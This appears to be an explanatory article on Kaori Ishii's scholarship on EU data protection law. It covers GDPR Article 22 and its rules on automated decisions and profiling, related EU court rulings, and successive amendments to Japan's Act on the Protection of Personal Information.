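# Kaori Ishii on EU data protection law, the GDPR and the Japan–EU adequacy decision

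## Who is Kaori Ishii, and what is her book on EU data protection law about?

Kaori Ishii is a Japanese legal scholar who compares the privacy and data protection laws of Japan, Europe and North America. She is a professor at Chuo University in Tokyo and, since November 2025, dean of its Faculty of Global Informatics. In January 2020, Keiso Shobo published her *EU Data Protection Law* (EUデータ保護法), a 382-page study in Japanese of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and two related EU texts. The last chapter discusses Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), which the government was then preparing to amend.

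### From legal practice to comparative law

Ishii qualified as a lawyer in 1999, practised at a law firm and then joined a company's legal department, where responsibility for the APPI led her to data protection law. She recalls in *プライバシー権の本質を探り、個人情報保護法制のあり方を明らかにする*, a profile on Chuo's website, that the internet was spreading fast and Japan had just passed a data protection law that covered private companies. She enrolled at Chuo's graduate school of law while still working. In 2004 she became an assistant at the Institute of Information Security, a graduate university, and in 2007 she completed a doctorate on how the right to privacy developed and how data protection statutes grew out of it, mainly in Europe and the United States. She taught at the University of Tsukuba from 2010 to 2019, with a year as a visiting professor in Toronto, before returning to Chuo.

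Her first book, in 2008, covered the history of the right to privacy and the principles of data protection law. Her second, in 2014, covered the present and future of the APPI. She replaced it with a 528-page new edition, which Tsukuba lists in English as *The Present and Future of Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2017). *石井 夏生利*, her entry in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, lists that edition as a result of a project she led on data leaks and the unlawful acquisition of personal data in several countries. In September 2019 she and Taro Komukai published an introduction to the GDPR for general readers, and the longer scholarly book followed four months later.

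Chuo University's *ISHII Kaori* (2025), a record of her posts and publications, also lists articles on credit card data, the "right to be forgotten", avatars and generative AI. Two more articles, from 2018 and 2019, cover the regulation of profiling, the automated evaluation of people from their data. In 2020 she won a prize from KDDI Research for an article on the concept of consent in EU data protection laws. With Masahiro Sogabe and Ryoji Mori she edited a commentary of more than 1,100 pages on the APPI (2021), and the first volume of its second edition came out in 2025. Since 2023 she has been a specialist member of the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), which enforces the APPI. She wrote the EU book before that appointment.

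### The GDPR and the APPI

The GDPR is the EU's main law on what organisations may do with information about people. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and has applied it since 25 May 2018. Shortly before that date, the Japan Institute for Overseas Investment (JOI, 2018) explained to Japanese companies that this single regulation would replace the national laws that member states had based on a 1995 directive.

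The *data subject* is the person the data are about. The *controller* is the body that decides why and how to use the data, and it has most of the duties. A *processor* is a body that handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a bank scores loan applicants and stores the scores on a cloud company's servers, the applicants are data subjects, the bank is the controller, and the cloud company is its processor.

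Each member state has an independent data protection authority to enforce these duties, and the authorities work together in the European Data Protection Board. The maximum fine is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rules can also apply to companies outside the EU, so a firm in Osaka with European customers may have to follow them. JOI suspected that the size of the fines contributed to the press attention in Japan, and added that many companies were still not ready.

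Ishii's book deals with both EU regulations and EU directives, which take effect differently. A regulation applies directly in every member state and overrides national law, whereas each state has to carry out a directive through its own legislation. JIPDEC's *欧州一般データ保護規則（GDPR）の概要* (2019), an overview from the foundation that runs Japan's PrivacyMark certification scheme, warns that the GDPR leaves some matters to the states, such as employees' data and certain exceptions for research, and that the states have settled them quite differently. A company therefore has to read national law as well, and sometimes the relevant law is labour law instead of data protection law.

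Japan passed the APPI in 2003 and has amended it several times. It covers every business that handles personal information, with stricter rules for "personal data", the Act's term for personal information held in a searchable database. A business may generally use personal information for the purpose it has specified, but it needs the person's consent, with some exceptions, to pass personal data to a third party. Shiseido Shoten's *監修のことば* (2024), an editor's preface to a book on the Act, describes these rules as hard to follow even for lawyers and points out that the Act's statement of purpose does not give privacy prominence. In the EU, by contrast, the Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the protection of personal data a right in itself, and the GDPR exists to protect that right.

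### One statute among several

In the preface to *EUデータ保護法*, Ishii complains that ever since the European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, attention in Japan had gone almost entirely to the regulation's effect on businesses and to the prospect of an adequacy decision, the EU's finding that another country protects data well enough to receive them freely. The literature on the GDPR was already enormous. She argues that the GDPR is the centre of EU data protection law but only one of several statutes that make it up. She also argues that rules about something as hard to grasp as information tend to become a puzzle, and that lawmakers who want to keep them clear need a global outlook and a view of the whole.

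She uses "EU data protection law" to mean the GDPR, a directive on data in criminal justice, and a proposed regulation on privacy in electronic communications. The word "General" in the GDPR's title partly supports this usage. JIPDEC explains that it distinguishes the GDPR from the criminal justice directive, because the GDPR does not cover criminal investigation or national security. The GDPR therefore does not set out what EU law allows the police to do with a suspect's data.

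Ishii finds that the three texts have a common design. All three are based on the right to the protection of personal data in Article 8(1) of the Charter and Article 16(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. They also rely on independent supervisory authorities with expert knowledge and wide enforcement powers, and provide for sanctions. She says that together they indisputably form a strong system of protection.

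Earlier works had already treated EU data protection law as more than the GDPR. A year before Ishii's book, Natsui's *EUの個人データ保護法令と他の関連立法との関係に関する検討* (2019) examined for Japanese readers how the EU's data protection laws relate to its rules on public access to documents, on databases and on non-personal data. Bloomsbury Professional's English-language textbook *EU Data Protection Law* (2018) covers criminal justice and electronic communications, as well as data handling by the EU's own institutions, which is outside Ishii's three texts. Ishii's contribution was to work through the three texts in Japanese and add a chapter on Japanese reform.

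### The three chapters on EU law

Chapter 1 covers the GDPR and the official guidance on interpreting it. It is a heavily revised version of a chapter in Ishii's 2017 book and follows the order of the regulation. The National Diet Library's catalogue lists an opening section on the GDPR as a whole, followed by sections on the regulation's first chapter (general provisions) and second chapter (principles). A lawyer can therefore use the chapter much like a commentary, looking up the part of the regulation that matters to a case.

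Court rulings can quickly make a chapter like this out of date, and one on transfers of data abroad came within months. The GDPR forbids sending personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) unless one of its exceptions applies. Many companies sending data to the United States relied on an arrangement called the Privacy Shield, in force since August 2016. On 16 July 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in the case known as *Schrems II*. JOI (2020) described the judgment as a major blow to the framework for transfers, and JIPDEC's *ビジネス変革とプライバシー保護の両立* predicted that the effects on cross-border business would spread. Ishii had finished her preface on 7 December 2019, so her book could not take account of the judgment.

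Chapter 2 has aged worst. Its subject is the ePrivacy Regulation, which the Commission proposed in January 2017 to replace a directive of 2002. Mitsubishi Research Institute's *EU・eプライバシー規則(案)に関する議論の状況* (2020), a paper for a study group at Japan's communications ministry, sets out what the draft would have changed:

- It would have extended the rules from traditional telecoms to internet calls, messaging services and webmail.
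- It covered metadata (data about a message, such as who sent it and when) as well as the content.
- It protected the communications of companies too, where the GDPR protects only individuals.

Lawyers call such a text a special law to the GDPR, meaning that its more specific rules take precedence over the GDPR's general ones on the matters it covers.

The EU had not adopted the draft by the end of November 2019, so Ishii worked mainly from the Commission's original proposal and followed events up to September of that year. She expected the draft to change substantially before adoption, but still thought it worthwhile to record one stage of the process.

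The EU never adopted the ePrivacy Regulation. The member states agreed on a common text in early 2021. According to Kamata (2021), in *ePrivacy規則 閣僚理事会案について*, it would have let websites set cookies without consent for some purposes, such as measuring their audience, and let users give consent through their browser settings. But Foo (2025), in *EU ditches plans to regulate tech patents, AI liability, online privacy*, reported for Reuters that disputes continued over cookies and over detecting and deleting child abuse material. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement and newer legislation had made the text outdated. It approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, and the notice, the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), appeared in the EU's Official Journal that October. EDRi, a network of digital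 rights groups, blamed industry lobbying and some member states in *The ePrivacy Regulation proposal has been withdrawn* (2025).

The 2002 directive therefore remains in force, along with the national laws that implement it, such as Germany's act on data protection in telecommunications and digital services, according to the law firm CMS (2025). This does little to weaken Ishii's thesis, because an older law still covers electronic communications alongside the GDPR. It does weaken her claim about a common design, because one of the three texts she compared never became law, and the directive leaves the choice of enforcer and the penalties largely to each member state.

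Ishii now also points to the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two later EU laws on online platforms that contain their own data protection rules. The Digital Markets Act, for example, restricts how the largest platforms may combine personal data from different services.

The directive covered in chapter 3 has lasted better. The EU adopted it on 27 April 2016, the same day as the GDPR, and the two form what Ishii calls the data protection reform package. It governs the authorities that prevent, investigate and prosecute crimes or carry out sentences, and it replaced a 2008 Council decision. It drew some interest in Japan at the time, and the Japan Civil Liberties Union released a Japanese version, *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a few weeks before Ishii signed her preface.

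### The chapter on Japan and its limits

The first three chapters mostly describe and organise EU law. In chapter 4, Ishii makes an overall recommendation for Japan's data protection system and gives her own opinions on individual points. She limited the chapter to the questions under discussion in October 2019 in the government's review of the APPI. The 2015 amendment requires the government to conduct such a review every three years and to consider international developments, new technology and the growth of industries that use personal information.

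She admits in the preface that this is too narrow for the book she had written. Since the book has chapters on electronic communications and criminal justice, she says, it should also have discussed how Japan protects personal information in those two fields. But reviewing the APPI alone raised so many questions that she left the wider study for later. She also says that Japanese debate focuses too much on that Act, although the country has rules on personal information in other statutes whose titles don't mention it. The omission is a real gap, because her chapter on Japan covers little besides the APPI even though her main advice to readers of EU law is to look beyond the GDPR.

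Japan's parliament has since amended the APPI, first in 2020 and then more extensively in 2021. Until the 2021 reform, Japan had separate general statutes for private companies and government agencies. Uga (2021), in *Shin / Kojin-Jōhō Hōgo-hō no chikujō kaisetsu*, describes the end of this division as a great transformation. Chapter 4 is therefore evidence of what Ishii thought just before these reforms, but not a guide to the Act now in force.

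The preface also sets out two tasks for Japanese scholars of information law, which are to convey foreign law accurately at home and to explain Japanese law abroad. Ishii says the book is devoted almost entirely to the first. On the second, she notes that outsiders had never assessed Japan's system until the EU examined it for the adequacy decision of January 2019, and she warns that Japan will have to keep working to retain its adequacy status.

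### Horibe's recommendation

The book opens with a foreword by Masao Horibe, an emeritus professor at Hitotsubashi University and former chair of the PPC. He calls it required reading for the debate on amending the APPI. He argues that Japan has to discuss parts of that amendment in relation to EU law, and that the book explains EU law and then takes positions on Japanese law. He also recommends it to anyone who wants an overall picture of EU data protection law for research or practice. As evidence of Ishii's command of the field, he cites the four single-author books she wrote in little more than twelve years, each several hundred pages long.

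Horibe was responsible on the Japanese side for the talks that led to the adequacy decision, and he says this is why chapter 4 caught his eye. He also supervised Ishii's doctoral studies, and she thanks him in the preface for recommending each of her single-author books. His foreword carries weight as a former regulator's opinion that Japan could not sensibly revise the APPI without studying EU law, but its praise for the book is not independent.

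## How does she explain the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and profiling?

Ishii explains how these rules apply to consumer credit in an August 2018 article on credit card data in no. 7 of *CCR*, the Japan Credit Association's journal. The views reported here come from that article, which appeared seventeen months before her book. She concludes that the "logic involved" in an automated decision, which the GDPR requires companies to explain, means the reasons and the result. She regards human intervention, the right to have a person look at such a decision, as the unsettled problem. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has since adopted a similar reading of "logic involved" but has left the question of human intervention largely unsettled.

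Profiling, which may evaluate a person's health, reliability or economic situation, overlaps with automated decisions but is not the same. A credit score is a typical profile. The scorer groups an applicant with people who have similar characteristics and assumes that the applicant will repay as they did. An automated decision need not involve a profile. For example, a speed camera can trigger a fine without anyone evaluating the driver's character or habits.

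### What Article 22 forbids and allows

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, with or without profiling, that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the examples of online recruitment without human involvement and the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

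The word "right" in Article 22(1) suggests that a person has to invoke it. The Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that issued guidelines on profiling, read the paragraph as a ban that applies whether or not anyone does. The CJEU agreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency it concerned, and described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle. A bank can therefore violate it even if no customer has complained.

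Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The data subject has given explicit consent.

Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on a contract or consent to make an automated decision must provide safeguards, including at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express one's point of view and contest the decision. If a statute authorises the decision, the statute must provide the safeguards. The CJEU held in *SCHUFA* that these must include the same three rights, and that the statute must require controllers to use sound statistical methods, keep the risk of error low and prevent discrimination.

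Article 22(4) limits the use of sensitive data, which include data on health, religion, political opinions and trade union membership. Even a decision that fits one of the exceptions may not be based on such data unless the person has explicitly consented to their use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards are again required. Card companies have reason to take care because payments to clinics, churches or a political party can reveal much of this information.

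### Objecting and being informed

Article 21 gives a separate right to object, which covers profiling even when no decision follows. It applies when the controller's legal ground for using the data is a public task or its own legitimate interests. The data subject must give a reason based on their particular situation. The controller must then stop, unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests or it needs the data for legal claims. The right to object to direct marketing is absolute, so if a card company analyses spending to choose which offers to send, a customer can end this without giving any reason. Article 21 does not help a loan applicant whose bank scores them because it needs the score for the contract, since the bank is then relying on a different legal ground.

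Articles 13 to 15 set out the duties to inform. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, and Article 14 applies when it gets the data from somewhere else. Under both, the controller must provide the information without being asked. Article 15 lets the person request it later. All three use the same wording to require the controller to disclose that it makes automated decisions, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and likely consequences for the person. For a loan, the consequences might be a refusal or a higher interest rate.

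The GDPR guarantees this information "at least" for decisions that fall under Article 22. These provisions do not clearly require a controller to explain the logic of other profiling, though it may well choose to. So whether a refused borrower can demand an explanation depends first on whether Article 22 covers the refusal.

### One loan application, handled in three ways

Ishii takes from the Working Party guidelines a way of sorting these situations. Suppose that someone applies to a bank for a loan online:

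- In *general profiling*, the bank's software evaluates the person, for example by placing them in a risk group, but nobody has yet decided anything. The GDPR's ordinary rules apply, including Article 21 where its conditions hold.
- In a *human decision based on a profile*, the software produces a score and a loan officer considers it before deciding whether to lend. Article 22 does not apply, provided that the officer's part is a real one.
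- In a *decision by algorithm alone*, the system approves or refuses the loan and sends the applicant the answer, without any meaningful assessment by a person beforehand. Article 22 applies in full.

Under the guidelines, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 by having an officer pass on whatever the software produces. The officer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and should consider all the relevant data. An officer who approves 300 refusals in an afternoon without opening a file would almost certainly not meet that standard.

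The *SCHUFA* case complicated this scheme. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to reveal which factors it had used and how it had weighted them because, it said, these were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

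The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when the score plays a determining role in the lender's decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumers with insufficient scores in almost all cases. The CJEU therefore rejected SCHUFA's position that it had only profiled OQ and that any decision was the lender's.

The Court's main reason was practical. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the credit agency would not have to explain its logic to OQ. The lender might have to, but it generally would not have the information, so nobody could fulfil her right to an explanation.

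The three cases still describe how a loan application can go, but they no longer reliably show which rules apply. If a bank "draws strongly" on an outside agency's score, Article 22 applies even when a loan officer handles the final step. The court did not say how strongly, beyond the facts of the case, and its reasoning depended on there being three parties. For a bank that calculates its own scores, the test is probably still whether the officer really decides, as in the guidelines.

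After the ruling, credit agencies needed their own exception. The German court looked for one in national law but had serious doubts that the German provision on scoring qualified, because it regulated the use of a score and not its creation. The CJEU added that no such law may authorise profiling that breaks the GDPR's general principles or lacks one of its ordinary legal grounds.

### The interviews of February 2018

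Before any of this reached the court, Ishii had asked people in Europe how they understood these provisions. From 13 to 21 February 2018 she interviewed six sources in Brussels and Paris, including a card company, the data protection scholar Christopher Kuner, the European Commission and the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The Working Party had adopted the final version of its guidelines a week earlier, on 6 February, and the GDPR would not apply for another three months.

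Her interviewees disagreed about how much of the logic a company has to explain, whether a human can intervene when a system blocks a card in real time, and whether credit screening is "necessary" for a contract. She had only six sources, and none of them could yet draw on a decision applying Article 22. A card company also has money at stake in the answers, and officials' opinions do not bind the courts. The interviews are therefore good evidence of which questions were open in early 2018, but they give little support for any particular answer.

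### How much of the logic must a company explain?

On the first question, Ishii read the rules as requiring that people be told the reasons and the result. Under that reading, a bank could comply by telling a refused applicant what had counted against them, without disclosing its scoring formula.

In 2018 one could argue for much less. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 but not in Article 22, and a recital is not binding on its own. A company could argue that giving every customer the same general description of its system was enough. Others could argue that customers needed much more, since a person can hardly check a score without knowing how the company calculated it.

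The CJEU dealt with both positions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the agency had already met its obligation.

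CK went to court again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive all of the following:

- the personal data used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

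The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. It reasoned that people cannot contest a decision effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. The company must therefore describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, even if the system is complicated, so that the person can see which of their data it used and how.

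But the court did not adopt the expert's list as the standard. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not an adequate explanation, because most people could not understand it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. An agency might tell an applicant that she would have passed with two fewer missed payments.

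This is close to what Ishii wrote seven years earlier, and both parts of her formula have a counterpart in the judgment. She and the court both drew on the Working Party guidelines, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. The court cited the guidelines' advice that a company should find simple ways to give the rationale or criteria behind a decision, but need not disclose the full algorithm. Still, the court's standard is more demanding than "the reasons and the result". Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a result and something like a reason, but neither seemed to match the assessment that had lost her the contract. The court's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" is meant to address that problem.

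The ruling also limits the defence that SCHUFA had used against OQ. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access where it would compromise a business secret, and the CJEU found that rule incompatible with the GDPR.

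### Human intervention

Ishii's other conclusion, that human intervention is an unsettled problem, has held up, since neither judgment defines the term. *SCHUFA* only lists it among the minimum safeguards. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains that the right to information exists so that people can express their view and contest the decision, but that passage omits human intervention, the remaining right in Article 22(3).

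Card fraud shows why the term is difficult. Suppose a customer is paying for a hotel abroad and the card company's system flags the payment as suspicious. The system has perhaps a second to block the card. No employee can examine the case in that time, and waiting for a proper review would defeat the purpose of the check.

If a person makes a real assessment before the decision, Article 22 does not apply. A review after the decision, at the customer's request, provides the safeguard in Article 22(3). Real-time blocking makes a prior assessment impossible, but the wording of Article 22(3) does not rule out a later review. On this reading, the card company may block first if one of the exceptions covers the decision and a competent employee will look at the case when the customer calls. Recital 71 also mentions that legislation may authorise fraud monitoring.

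Article 22 sets no deadline for the review, but the customer at the hotel desk needs an answer within minutes. It also doesn't specify what the reviewer has to know, or whether they may trust a model that has usually been right. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and ability to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit goes further for loans, giving borrowers a right to have the lender review an automated credit assessment, but it has no equivalent for blocked cards. Ishii was right to identify review as the harder problem, since a company can improve an explanation by writing it better, but a useful review needs staff with time and the freedom to overrule the software.

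### Is credit screening "necessary" for a contract?

Her interviewees' remaining dispute is over the exception that lenders would most like to use. A bank has to assess whether a borrower can repay, but it is less clear that the assessment has to be fully automatic, since banks lent money for centuries without software. Under the guidelines' narrow reading of "necessary", automation does not qualify if the bank could reach the same goal by an effective and less intrusive method. But under the same guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of job applications may need software to make a first selection, and an online lender could make a similar argument.

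If the contract exception fails, the bank can ask for explicit consent. This is a weak basis because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and an applicant who must agree to get the loan has little choice. Neither CJEU ruling settles the point. In *SCHUFA*, the court repeats the contract exception but does not say when a lender meets it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle the issue in the lenders' favour as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions, which opens Article 22, with a statement that controllers may take such decisions only in the three situations already listed. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

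The new opening would change less than it appears, since under *SCHUFA* the present text already allows automated decisions only in those three situations. The new test of necessity matters more, because it would remove the main argument against automatic credit screening. EDRi (2026) objected in February that changing the test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. In a position paper the next month, EDRi also criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The safeguards in Article 22(3) would not change, so the reform would let lenders automate more decisions without making it clearer what a human reviewer has to do.

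Member states, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, soon resisted the proposal. A first compromise draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), went to national delegations on 20 February. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), that draft appeared to drop the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22 and the proposed new definition of personal data.

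The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October. The position keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), so at least one of the February deletions survived. If the deletion concerning Article 22 survived too, the Commission's wording can return only through the talks with the European Parliament. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the proposed GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them on privacy. Until the Council and Parliament agree on a text, Article 22 applies as the EU adopted it in 2016, and a bank that screens applicants automatically still has to argue that doing so is necessary.

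## How does she say Japanese law differs from the GDPR, and should Japan follow the EU on profiling?

In her 2018 *CCR* article, Ishii contrasts the two systems most clearly on consent. Japanese law can accept implied consent, or a single consent to many uses given by agreeing to a company's terms of service. The GDPR requires consent that is free, specific, informed and separate from the contract. Ishii is more hesitant about profiling. She considers four ways Japan could regulate it, raises an objection or an open question about each, and advises lawmakers to ask first whether Japan needs a rule. Japan has amended the APPI several times since, most recently in July 2026, and still has no general rule on profiling.

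### Consent

A person applying for a credit card might accept terms that let the issuer share spending data with partner companies. In Japan, that clause can be enough for consent if the applicant could reasonably understand it. Under the GDPR, the issuer has to set the request apart from the rest of the contract, and silence or a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. If the card works without the sharing, the applicant should be able to refuse and still get the card. Anyone who agrees can withdraw consent later.

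Experts and organisations described the same practice to the PPC in the latest debate on amending the APPI, which the PPC summarised in *寄せられた意見の概要* (2025). One contributor wrote that large companies already manage with blanket consent in their terms. Another pointed out that official guidance for medical and care providers relies on implied consent.

The two laws also require consent for different things. In *Japan*, an article for the newsletter *Privacy Laws & Business*, Ishii notes that the APPI requires prior consent to collect personal information only if it is sensitive. Consent matters more when a business wants to pass data on or use it for a new purpose. The GDPR requires a legal ground for every use, but consent is only one of six, so a company that cannot get valid consent may be able to rely on a contract or its legitimate interests. The APPI instead has a list of exceptions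 and no general ground of that kind, which gives Japanese companies a reason to interpret consent loosely. If Japan copied the EU's definition of consent without the other grounds, its law could end up stricter than the GDPR in some situations.

In 2026, Japan's parliament reduced the need for consent but did not change the standard for it. Once the amendment is in force, a business will be able to share data without consent if the way it obtained the data makes clear that sharing them is not against the person's will. In his commentary on the new law, *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告*, Masayuki Watanabe (2026), a lawyer at the firm Miyake, gives the example of a booking site that sends a guest's details to the hotel. He warns that a line in the corner of the general terms will not make this "clear". The PPC still has to define the exception in its rules. The change brings Japan closer to the GDPR's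 contract ground, but the contrast that Ishii drew in 2018 remains.

### Four possible rules on profiling

The trade-offs between her four options are visible in the APPI itself and in the EU's experience with Article 22, the GDPR's provision on solely automated decisions:

- **A general duty with industry guidelines.** The Act would contain a short duty, such as to profile people fairly, and trade bodies would work out the details. Card companies are well organised and could probably do this. A company outside any trade body would have little to go by, and industry would be writing many of its own rules.
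- **A binding prohibition.** This is the closest to Article 22. Lawmakers would have to define what they were forbidding, which is hard to do well. The CJEU was still deciding what counts as an automated decision in 2023, seven years after the EU adopted the text.
- **A duty to make efforts.** Japanese statutes often use this form, and the APPI uses it for keeping data accurate. It is easier to pass because businesses only have to try, but for the same reason it is hard to enforce.
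- **An individual right beside correction and suspension of use.** People can already demand that a business correct their data or stop using them in certain cases. But the right to correction covers data that are factually wrong, and a prediction that someone will miss a payment is not a fact of that kind. A new right would also help only people who knew that a company had profiled them.

Ishii adds that data protection law need not deal with discrimination. For example, if an employer's software rejects women, Japan's equal employment opportunity law already forbids the result, whatever data the software used. Her argument is persuasive where such a law exists, but Japan has no general statute against discrimination, so a lender that scores foreign residents lower may not face an equally clear ban.

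Her advice to start with the need for a rule, rather than the gap with the EU, is sound as a method. A difference between two statutes does not show that it has harmed anyone in Japan. But need is hard to prove when people rarely learn that a company has scored them, so a legislature may wait a long time for good evidence.

These are her views from 2018, and chapter 4 of her book may not repeat the four options. Her 2019 article on profiling is titled as an overview of the GDPR's rules, not as a proposal for Japan. Chuo University lists it under *自由と正義*, the bar federation's journal.

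### Yamamoto's case for a rule

Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a law professor at Keio University, thought Japan did need rules. He examined profiling from a constitutional standpoint in *プロファイリングの法的諸論点（試論）* (2017) and restated two proposals at the start of *「完全自動意思決定」のガバナンス* (2019), an article in the communications ministry's journal.

The first proposal concerns sensitive information, which businesses generally need consent to acquire under the APPI. Yamamoto argues that they should also need consent to infer it, because otherwise a shop that needs consent to collect customers' health information could work it out from their purchases without asking. EU guidelines support his view, since they treat inferred sensitive data as sensitive. Under the PPC's guidelines, however, a record that someone bought a religious book merely suggests a belief and is not sensitive information. The proposal's weakness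 is that it depends on what counts as consent. If a clause in the terms of service is enough, companies will add one and continue making these inferences.

He also proposes that people should have some involvement in important decisions based on profiling, such as credit and hiring decisions, along the lines of Article 22.

Yamamoto, though, thinks the hard questions arise once a country has such a rule. The question of human involvement is still open, and it is also unclear how much a company must explain when its model has found patterns that make no intuitive sense. Even if the courts settled both points, an outsider could hardly tell whether the loan officer had really looked at the file.

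He reads the GDPR as dealing with this by getting companies to govern themselves. It does so in several ways:

- A company has to carry out an impact assessment when it bases important decisions on profiling. This provision omits the word "solely", so a bank cannot avoid the assessment by adding a loan officer to the process.
- Trade associations can write codes of conduct, which the data protection authority may approve.
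- Companies can have their safeguards certified.
- The EU guidelines also recommend audits of algorithms and ethics committees.

All of this costs money, and Yamamoto says the rules on fines give companies an incentive to pay for it. When an authority decides whether to fine a company and how much, it must consider the company's technical and organisational measures, its cooperation, and whether it followed an approved code. A company that has invested in good governance may therefore pay less, or nothing, if something goes wrong. He compares this with two 1998 US Supreme Court rulings on sexual harassment at work. The rulings allowed employers to escape liability if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the employer's procedures.

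This explains well why Article 22 cannot work through individual complaints alone. CK, the Austrian phone customer, waited more than five years between her first court victory and the CJEU's ruling. But the incentive is weaker than the American one, because the GDPR's rules on fines apply to violations in general and good governance is only one of many factors. In *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU also put more weight on individual rights than Yamamoto's reading suggests.

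Yamamoto cites Ishii's 2018 article in the law journal *Jurist* as a guide to the problem, and the self-regulation he describes resembles her option of a general duty with industry guidelines. He differs from her mainly in thinking that the case for a rule has already been made. His model also requires a regulator that can impose large fines, but in 2019 the PPC could not impose administrative fines.

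### The cookie case and the 2020 amendment

A clear example of harmful profiling came to light in Japan in August 2019. Recruit Career, which ran the job site Rikunabi, had been selling employers predictions of how likely individual students were to turn down a job offer. The PPC did not fine the company but issued it formal recommendations that August and again in December.

One version of the service relied on cookies, small files that let a website recognise a browser. Recruit Career knew which pages a browser had visited but said it did not know whose browser it was. The employer could match the score to a named applicant. Ishii explains that under the APPI, whether an online identifier such as a cookie is personal information depends on the case, and she links privacy violations through third-party cookies to a change in the law.

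That change was part of the 2020 amendment, which took full effect on 1 April 2022, according to the PPC's *今後の検討の進め方について* (2025). If a business supplies data from which it cannot identify anyone, but expects the recipient to link the data to a person, it must now check that the person has consented. Two other parts of the amendment matter for profiling. It banned the use of personal information in ways that may encourage or induce unlawful or unjust acts, which is now Article 19 of the APPI. It also widened people's right to have a business stop using their data, which now covers cases where the use is likely to harm their rights or legitimate interests.

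None of these provisions mentions profiling. The cookie rule would have made Recruit Career's service harder to run, but it regulates the transfer of data, not the scoring. It does not apply to an employer that makes the same prediction from its own records, because nothing is transferred. The wider right to stop the use of data is close to the last of Ishii's four options, although the student still has to find out about the score and show that harm is likely.

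### The 2026 amendment

The next review began in November 2023, and the PPC published the resulting reform policy, *制度改正方針* (2026), on 9 January 2026. Ishii and Yamamoto were among the eleven experts it had consulted, according to its slides *個人情報保護法のいわゆる３年ごと見直しについて* (2025). *ヒアリングの概要について* (2024), the PPC's summary of those hearings, lists four risks to individuals, the first being that someone evaluates and selects people, then acts on the result. Most of those consulted said the law should address all four in a balanced way.

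In the written opinions that the PPC summarised in 2025, one contributor saw no reason to tighten Japanese law merely to match foreign law unless there was a particular need. Another wanted a right to object, as in the GDPR, if Japan widened the exceptions to consent. Ishii and Yamamoto both submitted opinions, but the PPC published the contents without names. The first opinion resembles Ishii's position in 2018, but that is not enough to attribute it to her.

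The Diet passed the amendment on 10 July 2026, and the government promulgated it a week later as Law No. 56. Diet members had asked whether Japan needed rules like the GDPR's for companies that use AI analysis to hire, lend, insure or set prices. According to Watanabe, the government answered that Article 19 and the laws against discrimination in particular fields would deal with such cases. This answer is close to Ishii's point about discrimination and has the same gap in fields without such a law.

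The amendment affects profiling indirectly. Its most disputed part lets businesses share personal data, even medical histories, without consent if the recipient uses them only to produce statistics or for similar purposes, which can include training an AI model. The exception doesn't cover scoring individuals, so a lender could use the shared data to study how a hundred thousand people repay their loans but not to assess one applicant. An opposition proposal to exclude sensitive information from the exception failed in committee.

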